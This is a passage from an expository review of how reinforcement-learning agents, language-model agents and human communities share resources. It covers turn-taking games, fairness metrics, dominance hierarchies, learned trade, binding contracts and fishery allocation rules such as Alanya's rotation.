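In Gathering, the resulting programs divided the apples by territory, with each agent harvesting the area closest to it. In Clean Up, they sent more agents to clean when there was more waste, but didn't divide the river into territories. Since the models could write programs that assign territories, this difference suggests that something about cleaning itself makes territories less useful. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two games differ in other ways and a schedule that sets the number of cleaners doesn't necessarily rotate them.

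The learning explanation is also harder to apply to people. Human groups showed no significant improvement between their first and last episodes in either condition, so they probably didn't discover turn-taking by trial and error during the experiment. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues suggest that people bring habits from other video games, which often reward exploring the whole map, but the experiment didn't test this.

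An agent that sees others clean can also learn to stop cleaning. Guo, Fang and colleagues had teams of five language-model agents play the same map five times, with notes carried over between rounds. In seven of the eight models tested, the work became concentrated in fewer agents over time. After two rounds in which it removed no waste, one agent wrote, "Let them clean while I harvest." In the third round, it noticed that no apples were left and that all four others were in the orchard, so it set off to check the river. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues describe the same cue, but this agent responded only after the supply had stalled.

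Guo, Fang and colleagues also put five different models in one team. Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, even after noting that another agent never cleaned, while two of the other models almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team, but Claude ate far less than it had in that team.

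## Taking turns at a prize only one agent can have

An agent that takes a turn cleaning a river benefits every other agent, but a boat that takes a turn at a mooring leaves the other boat with only the prospect of using it tomorrow. Alternating at the mooring can be stable, but learners still have to discover it. People sometimes learn to alternate within a few dozen rounds, which gives a standard for judging artificial agents.

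### Two people and one good coffee shop

Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, invented a game called the Battle of the Exes. Two former partners take their coffee breaks at the same time in a town with two coffee shops, one better than the other. If they choose different shops, one gets better coffee than the other. If they choose the same shop, meeting spoils the break for both and they get nothing. The game resembles the two fishing spots described earlier, except that players who pick the same spot can't share it.

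Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 284 pairs of people online to steer avatars towards two targets. One target paid 1 cent and the other paid 2 cents in low-stakes games or 4 cents in high-stakes games. The two prizes swapped places at random between rounds. In some pairs, neither player could see the other's choice or change their own. Other pairs moved in real time, so each player could watch the other approach and turn away. Games lasted 50 or 60 rounds.

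| Average per pair | Blind, low stakes | Real time, low stakes | Blind, high stakes | Real time, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Fairness | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Unpredictability | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Efficiency is the share of rounds without a tie, since all such rounds pay out the same total. Two players who chose by tossing coins would have an efficiency of 0.5. Fairness is the number of times the less successful player won the larger prize, divided by the number of times the more successful player did. Players who could see each other move had fewer ties at both stake levels, but their advantage in fairness was statistically significant only at high stakes.

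These averages don't show how often people alternated. If a coin flip decided who got the larger prize in every round without a tie, fairness would average about 0.8, higher than for any group of pairs. The scores tended to form two clusters, so some pairs probably shared the larger prize evenly while in others one player dominated.

Players can also share the prizes fairly without taking turns. One always goes to the top target and the other to the bottom one, and because the prizes are placed at random, their winnings even out on average. Pairs that chose without seeing each other move used this convention more often than pairs that moved in real time. This suggests that seeing each other move favours alternation, though a count of alternating pairs would be more direct evidence.

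Real-time play made the sequence of outcomes more regular only at high stakes. At first, players in high-stakes games kept heading for the larger prize longer than players in low-stakes games did before one of them turned away. By about a third of the way through, they were turning away sooner. Hawkins and Goldstone argue that when little is at stake, people can settle each round as they go, but costly disputes push them to agree on a lasting rule.

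In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) gave pairs of people a colour-matching task and found that pairs with more information took longer to settle on a convention. The participants were not competing for a prize, however.

### Alternating on a fast road

Yielding is better than a tie in the Battle of the Exes, but Helbing and colleagues studied a contest in which clashing is better than yielding. Two drivers each choose between a freeway and a side road. If they choose different roads, the one on the freeway gets 300 points and the other loses 100. If both take the freeway, both get 0, and if both take the side road, both lose 200.

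Adding 100 to every payoff turns this into the mooring game with V = 400 and s = 0.25, except that both players do even worse if both yield. Two drivers who alternate average 100 points each.

Of 24 pairs of people, 17 settled into alternating within 300 rounds. Most swapped every round, but a few took longer turns. The instructions made alternating easier because they included a hint that everyone could average 100 points with "variable, situation-dependent decisions". This hint made people change routes 75 per cent more often than in control experiments.

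Changing routes matters because alternation has to start somewhere. One driver must leave the freeway just as the other returns to it. If the drivers change routes at random, with frequencies $r_1$ and $r_2$, the average wait for the first such swap is

$$T = \frac{2}{r_1 r_2}.$$

Two drivers who each change routes in one round out of five would wait 50 rounds to swap routes. For four drivers, two of whom must move each way, Helbing and colleagues' general formula gives nearly 1,700 rounds. A single swap often doesn't establish turn-taking, because the driver who has just reached the freeway is tempted to stay there.

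Groups of four rarely alternated within 300 rounds. But when two pairs that had already learned to alternate formed a group of four, they coordinated quickly, so the difficult part seems to be discovering alternation.

Helbing and colleagues reproduced this behaviour with simulated drivers that learned by trial and error. Each driver had a fixed response to every situation, such as "stay on the freeway if I was alone there". The driver dropped a response if its average payoff since the last comparable situation was lower than its average over the last two rounds. It also switched responses at random, more often when payoffs were poor and not at all once they reached the best possible average. These drivers learned to alternate, but drivers that never switched at random did not cooperate.

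### Learners that dislike falling behind

Q-learners can also solve the Battle of the Exes, but they may need far more practice than people do. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), in *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, trained pairs of Q-learners that remembered only the outcome of the previous round. In preliminary results for the blind version, the agents always learned to take turns if they had a discount factor above 0.995, a low learning rate and more than 100,000 episodes, whereas people needed about 25 rounds.

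Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla then made the agents averse to falling behind, which they call *loss aversion*. They used the envy term from the inequality formula described earlier, but compared the agents' totals over the last two rounds. With the envy weight α at 0.5 and a discount factor of only 0.9, fairness rose to about 1 within 10,000 episodes.

The two-round total helps explain why. Suppose the prizes are 4 and 1, and one agent always gets the larger one. The other agent's total is 2 against 8, and its penalty is half the gap, or 3 points, which leaves it with −2 each round. It would do better by refusing to yield, since repeated ties bring 0, and this makes domination unstable. If the agents alternate, each gets 5 points over any two rounds and neither has a penalty.

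When agents without loss aversion could change direction during a round, they learned to keep switching back and forth, so rounds dragged on until the experimenters imposed a time limit. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 in this version eliminated turn-taking. People, by contrast, coordinated better when they could see each other move.

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla judged turn-taking by the same fairness ratio that Hawkins and Goldstone used. The ratio is based on the number of wins, regardless of their order. If one agent took the larger prize 5,000 times in a row and the other then did the same, they would get the same perfect score as two agents that swapped every round.

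### The Honey-Jar Game

Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, designed a measure that does depend on order. They applied it to the earlier example of a race for a jar of honey, in which two to ten agents compete.

Every agent starts each episode two steps from the jar. In each round, all agents choose at the same time whether to move or stay, and the episode ends when at least one reaches the jar. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several but not all agents arrive together, each gets a small fixed share. If all arrive together, they jam the opening and get nothing. An agent that doesn't reach the jar also gets nothing, so unlike in the Battle of the Exes, there is no second prize.

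Papadopoulos and colleagues define *perfect alternation* as a pattern in which each of n agents wins alone exactly once in every run of n consecutive episodes. Their main measure, CALT (short for complete alternation), scores every such run, or window, and averages the results. The score for one window is

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}(n-Y_\ell)}{n(n-1)}\times\left(\frac{f}{\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $Y_\ell$ is the number of agents that reach the jar in episode ℓ of the window, τ is the total number of arrivals, and f is the number of agents that arrive at least once. The fraction on the left falls when agents arrive together, and the squared fraction falls when the same agents keep coming back.

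For example, suppose B wins, then C wins, then A and B arrive together. The number of agents that fail to arrive is 2, then 2, then 1, so the fraction on the left is 5/6. All three agents reach the jar, in four arrivals, so the squared fraction is (3/4)² = 0.5625. The window's score is about 0.47.

Perfect alternation has a CALT score of 1, and a monopoly scores 1/n². Two agents that move or stay at random arrive together in 18.5 per cent of episodes, and different agents win consecutive episodes about a third of the time by chance. Their expected CALT is 0.48, so a score of that size is not evidence of turn-taking.

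The table compares random agents with independent Q-learners, which trained for 1,000 episodes in pairs and about 385,000 in groups of ten. The last column follows from the formula.

| Agents | Random | Learners that remember the last winner | Learners without memory | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.486 | 0.322 | 0.315 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.359 | 0.142 | 0.134 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.243 | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.040 |
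| 8 | 0.147 | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 0.010 |

The learners scored below random agents in every case. Ten learners with memory did about as well as a group in which two agents alternate perfectly and the other eight never reach the jar.

### How fairness scores hid the failure

The larger groups looked successful by ordinary measures. For example, groups of five learners with memory had a score of 0.96 on a common fairness metric, which divides the lowest total reward in the group by the highest.

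These agents had similarly low totals partly because they often reached the jar together, and tied agents each get the same small reward. Five learners without memory collected only 46 per cent of the available reward, compared with 73 per cent for random agents. If one agent had taken every prize, the group would have collected all of the reward, so monopoly can't have been the main problem in these groups.

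The fairness score also leaves out any agent with a total of zero. If one agent in a group of five gets no honey and the other four share it equally, the score is a perfect 1. The equality measure that Perolat and colleagues used for the harvest game would give 0.8.

With two agents, the ordinary score did reveal the problem. One learner took most of the prizes, and fairness fell to 0.49.

### What remembering the last winner can do

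Remembering the last winner made little difference in groups of up to five, but it tripled CALT in groups of ten. Even there, learners with memory scored less than half as much as random agents.

Agents without memory seem unable to represent a perfect rotation, although Papadopoulos and colleagues state that agents could do so even without it. Every episode begins from the same positions, so once memoryless agents stop exploring and learning, they repeat the same moves and produce the same winner or tie every time. The best they can do is a monopoly, which always scores below random play on CALT. Their low scores therefore reflect what they could observe more than how well they learned.

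Agents that remember the last winner could take turns by agreeing on a fixed order in which B follows A, C follows B and so on. They would always know whose turn it was from who won last. But they still have to settle on the same order, and the number of possible rotations rises from one for two agents to 24 for five and 362,880 for ten.

The improvement in groups of ten may not reflect better coordination either, because memory may have raised scores by leaving the agents closer to random play. Memory multiplies the number of situations an agent has to learn about. In their companion paper, Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that larger groups never encountered many of these situations during training, which made their behaviour more variable.

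### Changing what a tie is worth

The Honey-Jar Game is also the closest thing yet to a test of divisibility among learning agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues kept the race the same but varied how much of the prize agents received in a partial tie. Each tied agent got either 1/n or 1/n² of the full prize, which in a group of five meant 20 points or 4.

The change had little effect, with CALT among learners with memory differing by at most 0.004 between the two rules. For pairs, the rules are identical because every tie involves both agents and gives no reward.

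Divisibility may still affect turn-taking. Under both rules, an agent that joins a partial tie gets something and an agent that holds back gets nothing, so arriving is the better choice in that episode whether the share is 20 points or 4. In the mooring game, the incentives change when s falls below 0, because a clash is then worse than yielding. Neither tie rule lowers the payoff from a tie below 0, but an experimenter could do so by fining agents that arrive together.

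A further check in the companion paper did change the incentives for pairs. Tied agents split the whole prize equally, which for two agents is like raising s from 0 to 1/2. CALT fell from 0.315 to 0.230 in pairs and by about 10 per cent in groups of three, but hardly changed in groups of ten.

The drop for pairs fits the prediction that agents have less reason to avoid each other when they can split a prize without loss. It doesn't mean that the pairs did worse, because CALT measures turn-taking and doesn't count sharing as a success. Two agents that shared the jar equally in every episode would have a CALT of 0, although each would get half the honey every time.

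### Why the learners failed

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest several causes that may reinforce one another. An agent that lets another win may wait n episodes for its own turn, so it has trouble connecting the sacrifice with the later reward. If the learning rule stops counting rewards when an episode ends, as it often does in games of this kind, the later win doesn't count.

The agents also change their policies at the same time, so each must learn while the others' behavior keeps changing. They then stop exploring together, after which no agent can start a rotation alone. They have no way to signal whose turn it is, and each agent's attempts to take the full prize disrupt what the others are learning.

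The training curves support the point about exploration. CALT rose while agents still explored a lot, then fell below the random level as exploration declined. The honey-jar learners reduced exploration on a fixed schedule whether or not they had found a good arrangement, whereas Helbing and colleagues' simulated drivers explored more when their payoffs were poor. Exploring in that way might help the honey-jar learners, and so might an external cue, like the counter in the fishery experiment, showing every agent whose turn it is. No published study has tested either change in this game.

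These results apply to simple learners that store one value for each situation and action, trained with a single set of learning parameters. Papadopoulos and colleagues also trained three agents with neural networks. These agents had a CALT of 0.126, compared with 0.134 for the simpler learners and 0.359 for random agents. But they had no memory of the last winner, so they couldn't have sustained a rotation.

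Papadopoulos and colleagues describe the experiment as a documented failure case and say that better learning methods might beat the random baseline. Their main claim, that ordinary scores may not reveal this kind of failure, doesn't depend on which algorithm failed.

### Why other pairs did better

In the Battle of the Exes, an agent that yields still gets a smaller prize, so it has a reason to leave the better one alone. In the Honey-Jar Game, an agent in a pair gets nothing whether it ties or yields, so it gains nothing by giving way in that episode. The Honey-Jar pairs also trained for only 1,000 episodes, while Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's pairs had 10,000 with loss aversion and needed more than 100,000 without it.

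Some of the apparent disagreement may come from the measures. A fairness ratio near 1 means two agents won equally often, but they might have won in random order or in long blocks. Someone could check this by calculating CALT for the loss-averse pairs, or by training loss-averse agents to race for the honey.

In *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020) got simulated pairs to match people's efficiency in only 50 or 60 rounds. The agents learned which prize to aim for at the start of each round and had a built-in reflex to steer away from each other. Their efficiency was 0.88 at high stakes and 0.86 at low stakes, close to the 0.84 people achieved in real time.

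When Freire and colleagues removed the reflex, efficiency fell to about 0.45, slightly worse than tossing coins. The reflex without learning gave about 0.5. The agents needed both the reflex and learning, and the reflex supplied behaviour that the honey-jar learners had to learn by trial and error. Freire and colleagues had chosen the learning parameters to fit the human data.

Even these agents didn't reliably take turns. Some pairs alternated, while in others one agent always took the larger prize. Average fairness was just under 0.7, about the same as for people and again lower than if a coin flip had decided who got the larger prize each time. Avoiding collisions seems to be much easier to learn, or to build in, than taking turns.

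### Monopolies and pecking orders

A monopoly prevents collisions and requires no memory. When agents meet different rivals in pairs, the same solution can produce a *dominance hierarchy*, in which one member of each pair regularly claims the prize and the other yields.

In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents to play chicken. In each episode, the agents met in random pairs and each chose hawk or dove. When a hawk met a dove, the hawk got 5 and the dove lost 2. Two doves got 0 each, and two hawks lost 10 each.

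Each agent knew only which opponent it was facing. The 300 groups developed 248 different hierarchies, and all but 17 of these were strict rankings from top to bottom. The other 17 contained cycles, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. Tossing a coin to decide which agent dominated in each pair would have produced a strict ranking only about 2 per cent of the time.

The dominant agent varied from group to group, although all the agents had the same learning rule and payoffs. When Rachum and colleagues added noise so that agents often mistook one opponent for another, the dominance relationships weakened. The agents settled who should yield by recognising their opponent, much as animals that respect ownership settle it by who arrived first.

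The hierarchies could also outlast their original members. Rachum and colleagues put two experienced agents into a group with four untrained ones. The newcomers reproduced about 80 per cent of the dominance relationships of the agents who had held their positions in the old group, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Experienced agents kept playing hawk against agents in positions they had dominated, so a newcomer in one of those positions lost 10 whenever it challenged them. It may then have learned to yield to other agents too.

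A pecking order is as efficient as taking turns in this game, since each pair earns 3 points in total either way, but it is very unequal. In a strict ranking of six agents, the top agent averages 5 points per episode and the bottom agent loses 2. If all six competed for a single jar at once, the same ranking would give the top agent a monopoly.

These agents had no memory of earlier meetings, so they couldn't have taken turns on purpose. The experiment shows that agents easily learn fixed roles when they can recognise one another, but not that they would choose fixed roles over turns if they could remember who had won last time.

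A designer who wants a fairer outcome can reward it directly, as with the agents that took turns cleaning when they had a reason to match one another's contributions. Jiang and Lu (2019) did this in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* with a method called FEN (Fair-Efficient Network), which rewards an agent more when the group's average payoff is high and its own payoff is close to that average.

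This gives a monopolist a reason to step aside, but not necessarily every other round. Two agents that each held a prize for a hundred rounds at a time could have nearly equal average rewards in the long run. The loss-averse agents compared only their last two rewards, so they had a reason to swap much sooner.

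## Splitting, trading and paying for shares

An agent competing for an indivisible resource either gets it or gets nothing, but when a resource comes in many units, an agent that holds most of them can also give some up, trade them for something else, or pay a rival to hold back.

### When a share isn't worth defending

Suppose one agent has ten fish and a rival has none. The first fish an agent eats is worth 10 points to it, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. Economists call this *diminishing returns*. If the holder loses 2.5 points each time it drives the rival away from a fish, it should defend eight fish and let the rival take the other two, which are worth only 3 points in total to the holder but 19 to the rival.

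The *tolerated theft* hypothesis holds that individuals with plenty of food let others take some because it is not worth defending. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) lists this among several explanations that researchers have proposed for food sharing.

The hypothesis depends on divisibility. If the ten fish were a single carcass that nobody could cut, it would be worth 55 points to its holder, which would willingly give up 2.5 points to keep it. The hypothesis also depends on diminishing returns. In the harvest game, every apple brings the same reward however many an agent has already eaten, so an agent never reaches a point where another apple is worth little to it.

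### Trade by the campfire

Garbus and Pollack built a world in which surplus food does lose its value. Four agents forage on a grid with fruit in the left corners and greens in the right corners. At every step, an agent eats a tenth of a unit of each food it carries. It gets a reward of 1 for eating both foods and only 0.1 for eating one. It can pick up all the food of one kind on its square or put down half a unit, but it can't tag other agents or make offers.

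Days and nights last 24 steps each. An agent in the dark can lose up to 10 points per step, and the only fully safe place is a campfire that lights nine squares in the middle of the map. A day is long enough to empty one patch, so agents usually come back with only one kind of food.

If two agents swap half a unit, each can eat both foods for five steps, which adds 4.5 points. Each also runs out of its own food five steps sooner, which subtracts 0.5, so the net gain is about 4.

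For about 45,000 training iterations, the agents sat by the fire and ate only what they had gathered. Then they began to exchange food, at first half a unit over three nights. In four of the five runs, they eventually formed two pairs that together swapped about nine units of each food over three nights. Partners stood one square apart and each put down half a unit. Then they changed places and picked up what the other had left.

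The distance between partners protects them, because an agent can take its food back if the other doesn't keep its side of the bargain. Garbus and Pollack tested this by taking control of one partner and trying to cheat, and the other partner saved its food every time. The agents were less careful about outsiders, and the experimenters stole from seven of the eight pairs.

In the fifth run, one agent gathered both foods and had little reason to trade. Two others shared a fruit patch, and the fourth had a patch of greens to itself. Before trading with one of the fruit gatherers, the fourth agent dropped some greens nearby. The other fruit gatherer went to collect them, leaving the pair alone. When the experimenters stopped the fourth agent from dropping greens, the other fruit gatherer got in the way of the trade and moved to grab the fruit on offer.

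Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, with a missed trade in place of the losses from a fight. It also resembles paying someone to stop being a nuisance. The behaviour appeared again in three of ten further runs in which one food was more plentiful than the other.

The remaining runs with unequal supplies are closer to the example of the ten fish. Patches of one food held six units and patches of the other held four. Agents with the plentiful food had more than they could eat, and at first they often dropped some without getting anything back. Agents with the scarcer food then learned to offer some in return, which gave the others a reason to drop more.

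The exchange rate settled close to one for one, although the supply ratio was three to two. Garbus and Pollack don't explain this. Perhaps the swapping method encourages equal trades, because an agent can withhold each half unit until its partner matches it.

Trade also depended on the harsh nights. When the experimenters cut the maximum night penalty from 10 points per step to 3, agents stayed out later to gather both foods for themselves. They traded less, earned less, and even lost more points to the penalty in total. With no penalty, some agents dropped food they didn't need, but they got little in return, even when two agents with different foods were close together. Trade also required the right amount of food. With too little, agents would eat it before they could trade, and with too much, they could live on leftovers and gather the other food the next day.

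### Barter with automatic exchange

Johanson and colleagues made trade easier to learn by building the exchange into their fruit market. Half of the ten players in each episode are apple farmers, which pick apples immediately but need 20 steps on average to pick bananas. They get a reward of 8 for eating a banana and 1 for eating an apple. The other half are banana farmers, with the picking speeds and rewards reversed.

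Players announce offers such as two apples for one banana, with at most three fruit on each side. When two players within four squares of each other have compatible offers, the environment swaps the fruit automatically, so neither player can take the other's fruit without giving its own.

Both sides gain at any exchange rate the game allows. An apple farmer gets 3 points from eating three apples, but even at the worst rate it can trade them for a banana worth 8 points. The rewards therefore don't determine the rate, yet it still varied with supply. The agents settled on three apples for three bananas when apple and banana trees were equally common, and on three apples for two bananas when apple trees were twice as common.

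Changes in taste had less consistent effects. When apples became more rewarding for everyone, their price rose but production hardly changed. At five times the usual reward, apple farmers ate many of their own apples instead of selling them. When apples became more rewarding only for banana farmers, neither the price nor production rose, although Johanson and colleagues had expected these farmers to outbid one another for apples.

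Indivisible fruit may have made this harder. With at most three fruit on each side of a trade, there are only seven possible prices. The next price above one banana per apple is three bananas for two apples, a 50% increase. Johanson and colleagues point out that such jumps could slow or prevent convergence.

Trade also depended on the agents having a reason to carry fruit. In the standard game, an agent that hasn't eaten for 30 steps loses 1 point per step until it eats. Trained agents almost never incurred this penalty, but when the experimenters removed it, trade practically disappeared. Agents ate their fruit soon after picking it and mostly picked the kind they preferred, so they had little to trade.

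Johanson and colleagues also replaced the offers with simpler actions for dropping fruit or giving it to the nearest player, but the agents soon stopped using these actions. An agent that drops an apple does best in the short run by picking it up again and eating it, and a trade requires two agents to refrain from doing this at the same time and place.

Garbus and Pollack's agents learned to trade by dropping food, probably because the campfire kept the same few agents close together with little else to do. Johanson and colleagues had considered a similar world, where identical agents like to eat two foods together but find them in different places. They reported that such agents learn to gather both foods for themselves more easily than they learn to trade. In Garbus and Pollack's world, the harsh nights put agents at a disadvantage if they gathered both.

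### Holding out for half

Agents that gain from a deal still have to divide the gain. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The money is easy to divide, but a responder who cares only about this round's payoff should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. People usually offer 40 to 50 per cent, and often refuse offers below 20 per cent.

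In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had pairs of Q-learners play this game repeatedly. In the main version, proposers could offer 30, 50 or 80 per cent, and responders chose one of the same three figures as the least they would accept. The players alternated roles and remembered both choices from the previous round.

Players mostly settled on equal splits if they had a low learning rate, which preserves earlier experience, and a high discount factor, which gives more weight to future rewards (for example, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9). Forgetful or impatient players more often settled on low offers.

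A simple calculation shows why patience helps. Suppose a responder always faces an offer of l, a share below one half, and a single refusal would make the proposer offer half from then on. Refusing costs the responder l now and gains it 0.5 − l in every later round, so it is worthwhile when

$$\frac{\gamma(0.5-l)}{1-\gamma} \ge l, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \gamma \ge 2l.$$

The threshold is 0.2 for an offer of 10 per cent and 0.9 for an offer of 45 per cent. The simulations show the same tendency. With γ at 0.9, players almost always chose equal splits when the low offer was 10 per cent, but only about half the time when it was 45 per cent.

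In the simulations, refusing a low offer didn't always lead to a better one. Some proposers switched to offering half, while others kept making low offers until the responder started accepting them. Once a pair had settled into either pattern, occasional random choices rarely changed it permanently.

The short menu of offers in *Decoding fairness* probably helped equal splits emerge. A proposer that had to offer more than 30 per cent could only jump to 50, so the experiment doesn't show whether learners would settle on half if they could offer 35 or 40. The learners also played 100 million rounds before the experimenters measured the results. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) describe another study in which Q-learners raised or lowered their offers instead of choosing from a fixed list. Valuing past experience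 and future rewards generally made those learners fairer too. Zheng, Ou and colleagues caution that other models of learning might reproduce the same behaviour, and that experiments have barely tested whether people learn this way.

The game enforced every refusal but did not require players to split equally. If a proposer could keep the money after the responder refused, holding out would achieve nothing.

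### Gifts that improved agents' aim

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents in the harvest game would use gifts to encourage one another to spare apples. Each of the ten agents had the usual tagging beam and a second beam that split a reward of 1 equally among the agents it hit. Lupu and Precup compared three ways of funding the gifts:

- The giver paid for each gift out of its own reward.
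- Each agent could give 40 gifts per episode at no cost to itself.
- Each agent earned one free gift for every two apples it collected.

Agents with free gifts did no better than agents without gifts. In all of these groups, the harvest collapsed between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500 before recovering. When agents paid for their gifts, the harvest dipped only briefly and reached its final level nearly 2,000 episodes sooner.

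Generosity wasn't the main reason. Agents exploring early in training sometimes gave gifts by accident, and the giver lost a point if another agent was in range. Lupu and Precup think that agents learned to tag whoever was in front of them partly to avoid this loss. By the time apples ran short, they were already good at tagging and could quickly reduce the number of agents harvesting.

Gifts may also have encouraged some restraint. When Lupu and Precup switched off both beams in a later test, every group ended up overharvesting, but the agents whose gifts came out of their own rewards got worse more slowly. Even these agents eventually stopped giving. They couldn't tell one another apart, so they had no way to favour agents that returned gifts, and nothing obliged a recipient to spare any apples.

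### Contracts that agents can't break

A payment is more likely to make an agent hold back if the agent gets it only for doing so. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract, a rule for transferring reward between agents depending on what they do. The contract is binding if every other agent accepts it. Agents can still act as they like, but the contract changes the reward each action brings.

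Their simplest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Under the contract, a lone defector pays the cooperator 1.5, so both get −1.5. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

In the harvest game, the contract makes an agent pay the others whenever it eats an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby. In the cleaning game, where cleaning otherwise earns nothing, the others pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes. The agents decide only the size of the payments and whether to accept them.

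Ordinary training worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did poorly with larger groups in the cleaning game. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest this was because agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to act under them. The researchers therefore trained agents under randomly chosen contracts first, then trained them to propose and accept contracts.

With this training, groups of four and eight earned more in both games than selfish agents did, with or without gifts. They also did at least as well as a single program that controlled every agent. But in the harvest game with two agents, selfish agents did best because the map was so large that they hardly got in each other's way.

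Another test involved road space, which is harder to split because two vehicles can't occupy the same stretch at once. An ambulance approaches a merge behind a line of slower cars. It loses 100 points for every step it is delayed, while each car loses only 1. The group does best if the cars let the ambulance through, but they have no reason to wait. The contract allowed the ambulance to share the benefit of going first by transferring reward to cars according to how far behind it they were. The group's total reward was much higher than with selfish agents.

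Contracts can increase the total reward without making shares equal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer could also charge 1 point for signing. The other player would then get −2, the same as without a contract, and the proposer would get 0. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can see the whole game and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats maximises the group's total reward. But the proposer takes the entire gain. A designer could limit the payments to make the split fairer, though this might reduce the total.

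Letting several agents propose contracts can also reduce the total. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) notes that players can use binding payments to manipulate one another. In *CoopEval* (2026), language models propose contracts and vote on which one to consider.

### Learned bargains and built-in rules

Christoffersen and colleagues' agents can't break a contract because the payments are part of their reward. In a real orchard, somebody would have to see who ate each apple, count the apples around it and collect the payment. The designers also supplied the norm of leaving isolated apples uneaten. The agents learned how much to charge for breaking it and how to behave once the charge applied.

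The agents at the campfire had no trading rule and nobody to enforce one, but they worked out a way to trade in which each agent could guard its own food. Divisibility probably helped, since an agent never had to risk more than half a unit at a time. But the method worked only for small swaps between partners standing next to each other, and it gave little protection against thieves.

Contracts might still work if enforcement sometimes failed. Suppose the payment of 1.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma went through only with probability c. A player that defected against a cooperator would gain 1 point and pay 1.5c on average, so cooperating would be at least as good when c is 2/3 or more. The threshold is the same against a defector. With a payment of 3, the threshold would fall to 1/3.

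## How human communities allocate resources by quantity, place and time

Unlike Christoffersen and colleagues' agents, people who share a fishing ground or a canal can't rely on automatic payments. They have to notice when somebody breaks an agreement and respond. Even so, some communities have for centuries kept *allocation rules*, which determine who may take how much, where or when.

### Ownership as a bundle of rights

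A village can control a fishing ground without anybody owning it in the usual sense. Schlager and Ostrom (1992), in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, break ownership into five rights:

- *Access* is the right to enter the resource.
- *Withdrawal* is the right to take something from it, such as fish or water.
- *Management* is the right to decide how, when and where people may harvest, and to make improvements.
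- *Exclusion* is the right to decide who may enter.
- *Alienation* is the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion.

In fisheries, people often hold these rights cumulatively:

| Position | Rights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised user | Access and withdrawal | Holders of Alaskan salmon and herring permits |
| Claimant | The above, plus management | Net fishers of Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal |
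| Proprietor | The above, plus exclusion | Newfoundland villages that trap cod |
| Owner | All five | Lobster fishers of Ascension Bay, Mexico |

The Jambudwip crews can't stop newcomers from joining the fishery, but they have rules about where to fish. No crew may set a net directly in front of or behind another crew's, because both would lose part of their catch. A spot belongs to the first crew to claim it, even if that crew moves elsewhere, but this right of first possession lapses at the end of the season.

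Alaskan permit holders can sell their permits but have no say over the rules, so these sales don't count as alienation. The Newfoundland villages, by contrast, can't sell their control of the fishing grounds, but they decide who fishes there and how. Schlager and Ostrom argue that such proprietors often have good reason to invest in a resource, because they and their children can keep the benefits.

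Lobster fishing off Maine provides some evidence that crews benefit from excluding outsiders. The state owns the fishing grounds, and by law anyone with a licence may fish there, but crews from some harbours kept outsiders away by cutting the ropes on the outsiders' traps. Schlager and Ostrom report a comparison of three defended grounds with three neighbouring ones that were open to outsiders. Crews on the defended grounds caught 60 per cent more lobsters per trap and earned about $22,900 a year, compared with $16,400 on the others.

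The income figures come from only 27 people. They also don't show how much the crews that had to fish elsewhere lost, and those crews may have crowded onto the undefended grounds. The experiment with a lone tagger in the harvest game left the same question open.

Fishers near Valença, in Brazil, ended years of fighting and tangled gear by giving each type of gear its own part of the estuary and drawing lots for the order in which boats used the best spots. They managed for decades without a right to exclude outsiders because nobody else wanted to fish there. Then the government arranged bank loans for nylon nets. The established fishers didn't qualify, but wealthier people did, and they hired inexperienced crews to fish there. The resulting dispute led to shootings and wrecked equipment, and everyone took whatever spots they could. Old and new crews overfished the estuary and eventually abandoned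 it.

### Alanya's lottery and daily rotation

The fishers of Alanya, on the Turkish coast, combined spots and turns into a schedule for a whole fishery. *All CPRs Are Not Created Equal* (Blomquist, Schlager and Tang, 1991) reports that before 1960 there were fifteen fishers and fifteen good spots, so the fishers had little reason to fight. As more boats joined, crews crowded the best spots, set nets that cut off one another's fish, and sometimes fought.

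Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade experimenting with rules. *Governing the Commons* describes the system they arrived at:

1. Each September, the fishers list all the usable fishing sites by name, along with every licensed fisher, whether or not they belong to the cooperative.
2. They draw lots for starting sites.
3. Until January, each boat moves one site east every day.
4. From then until May, each boat moves one site west every day.

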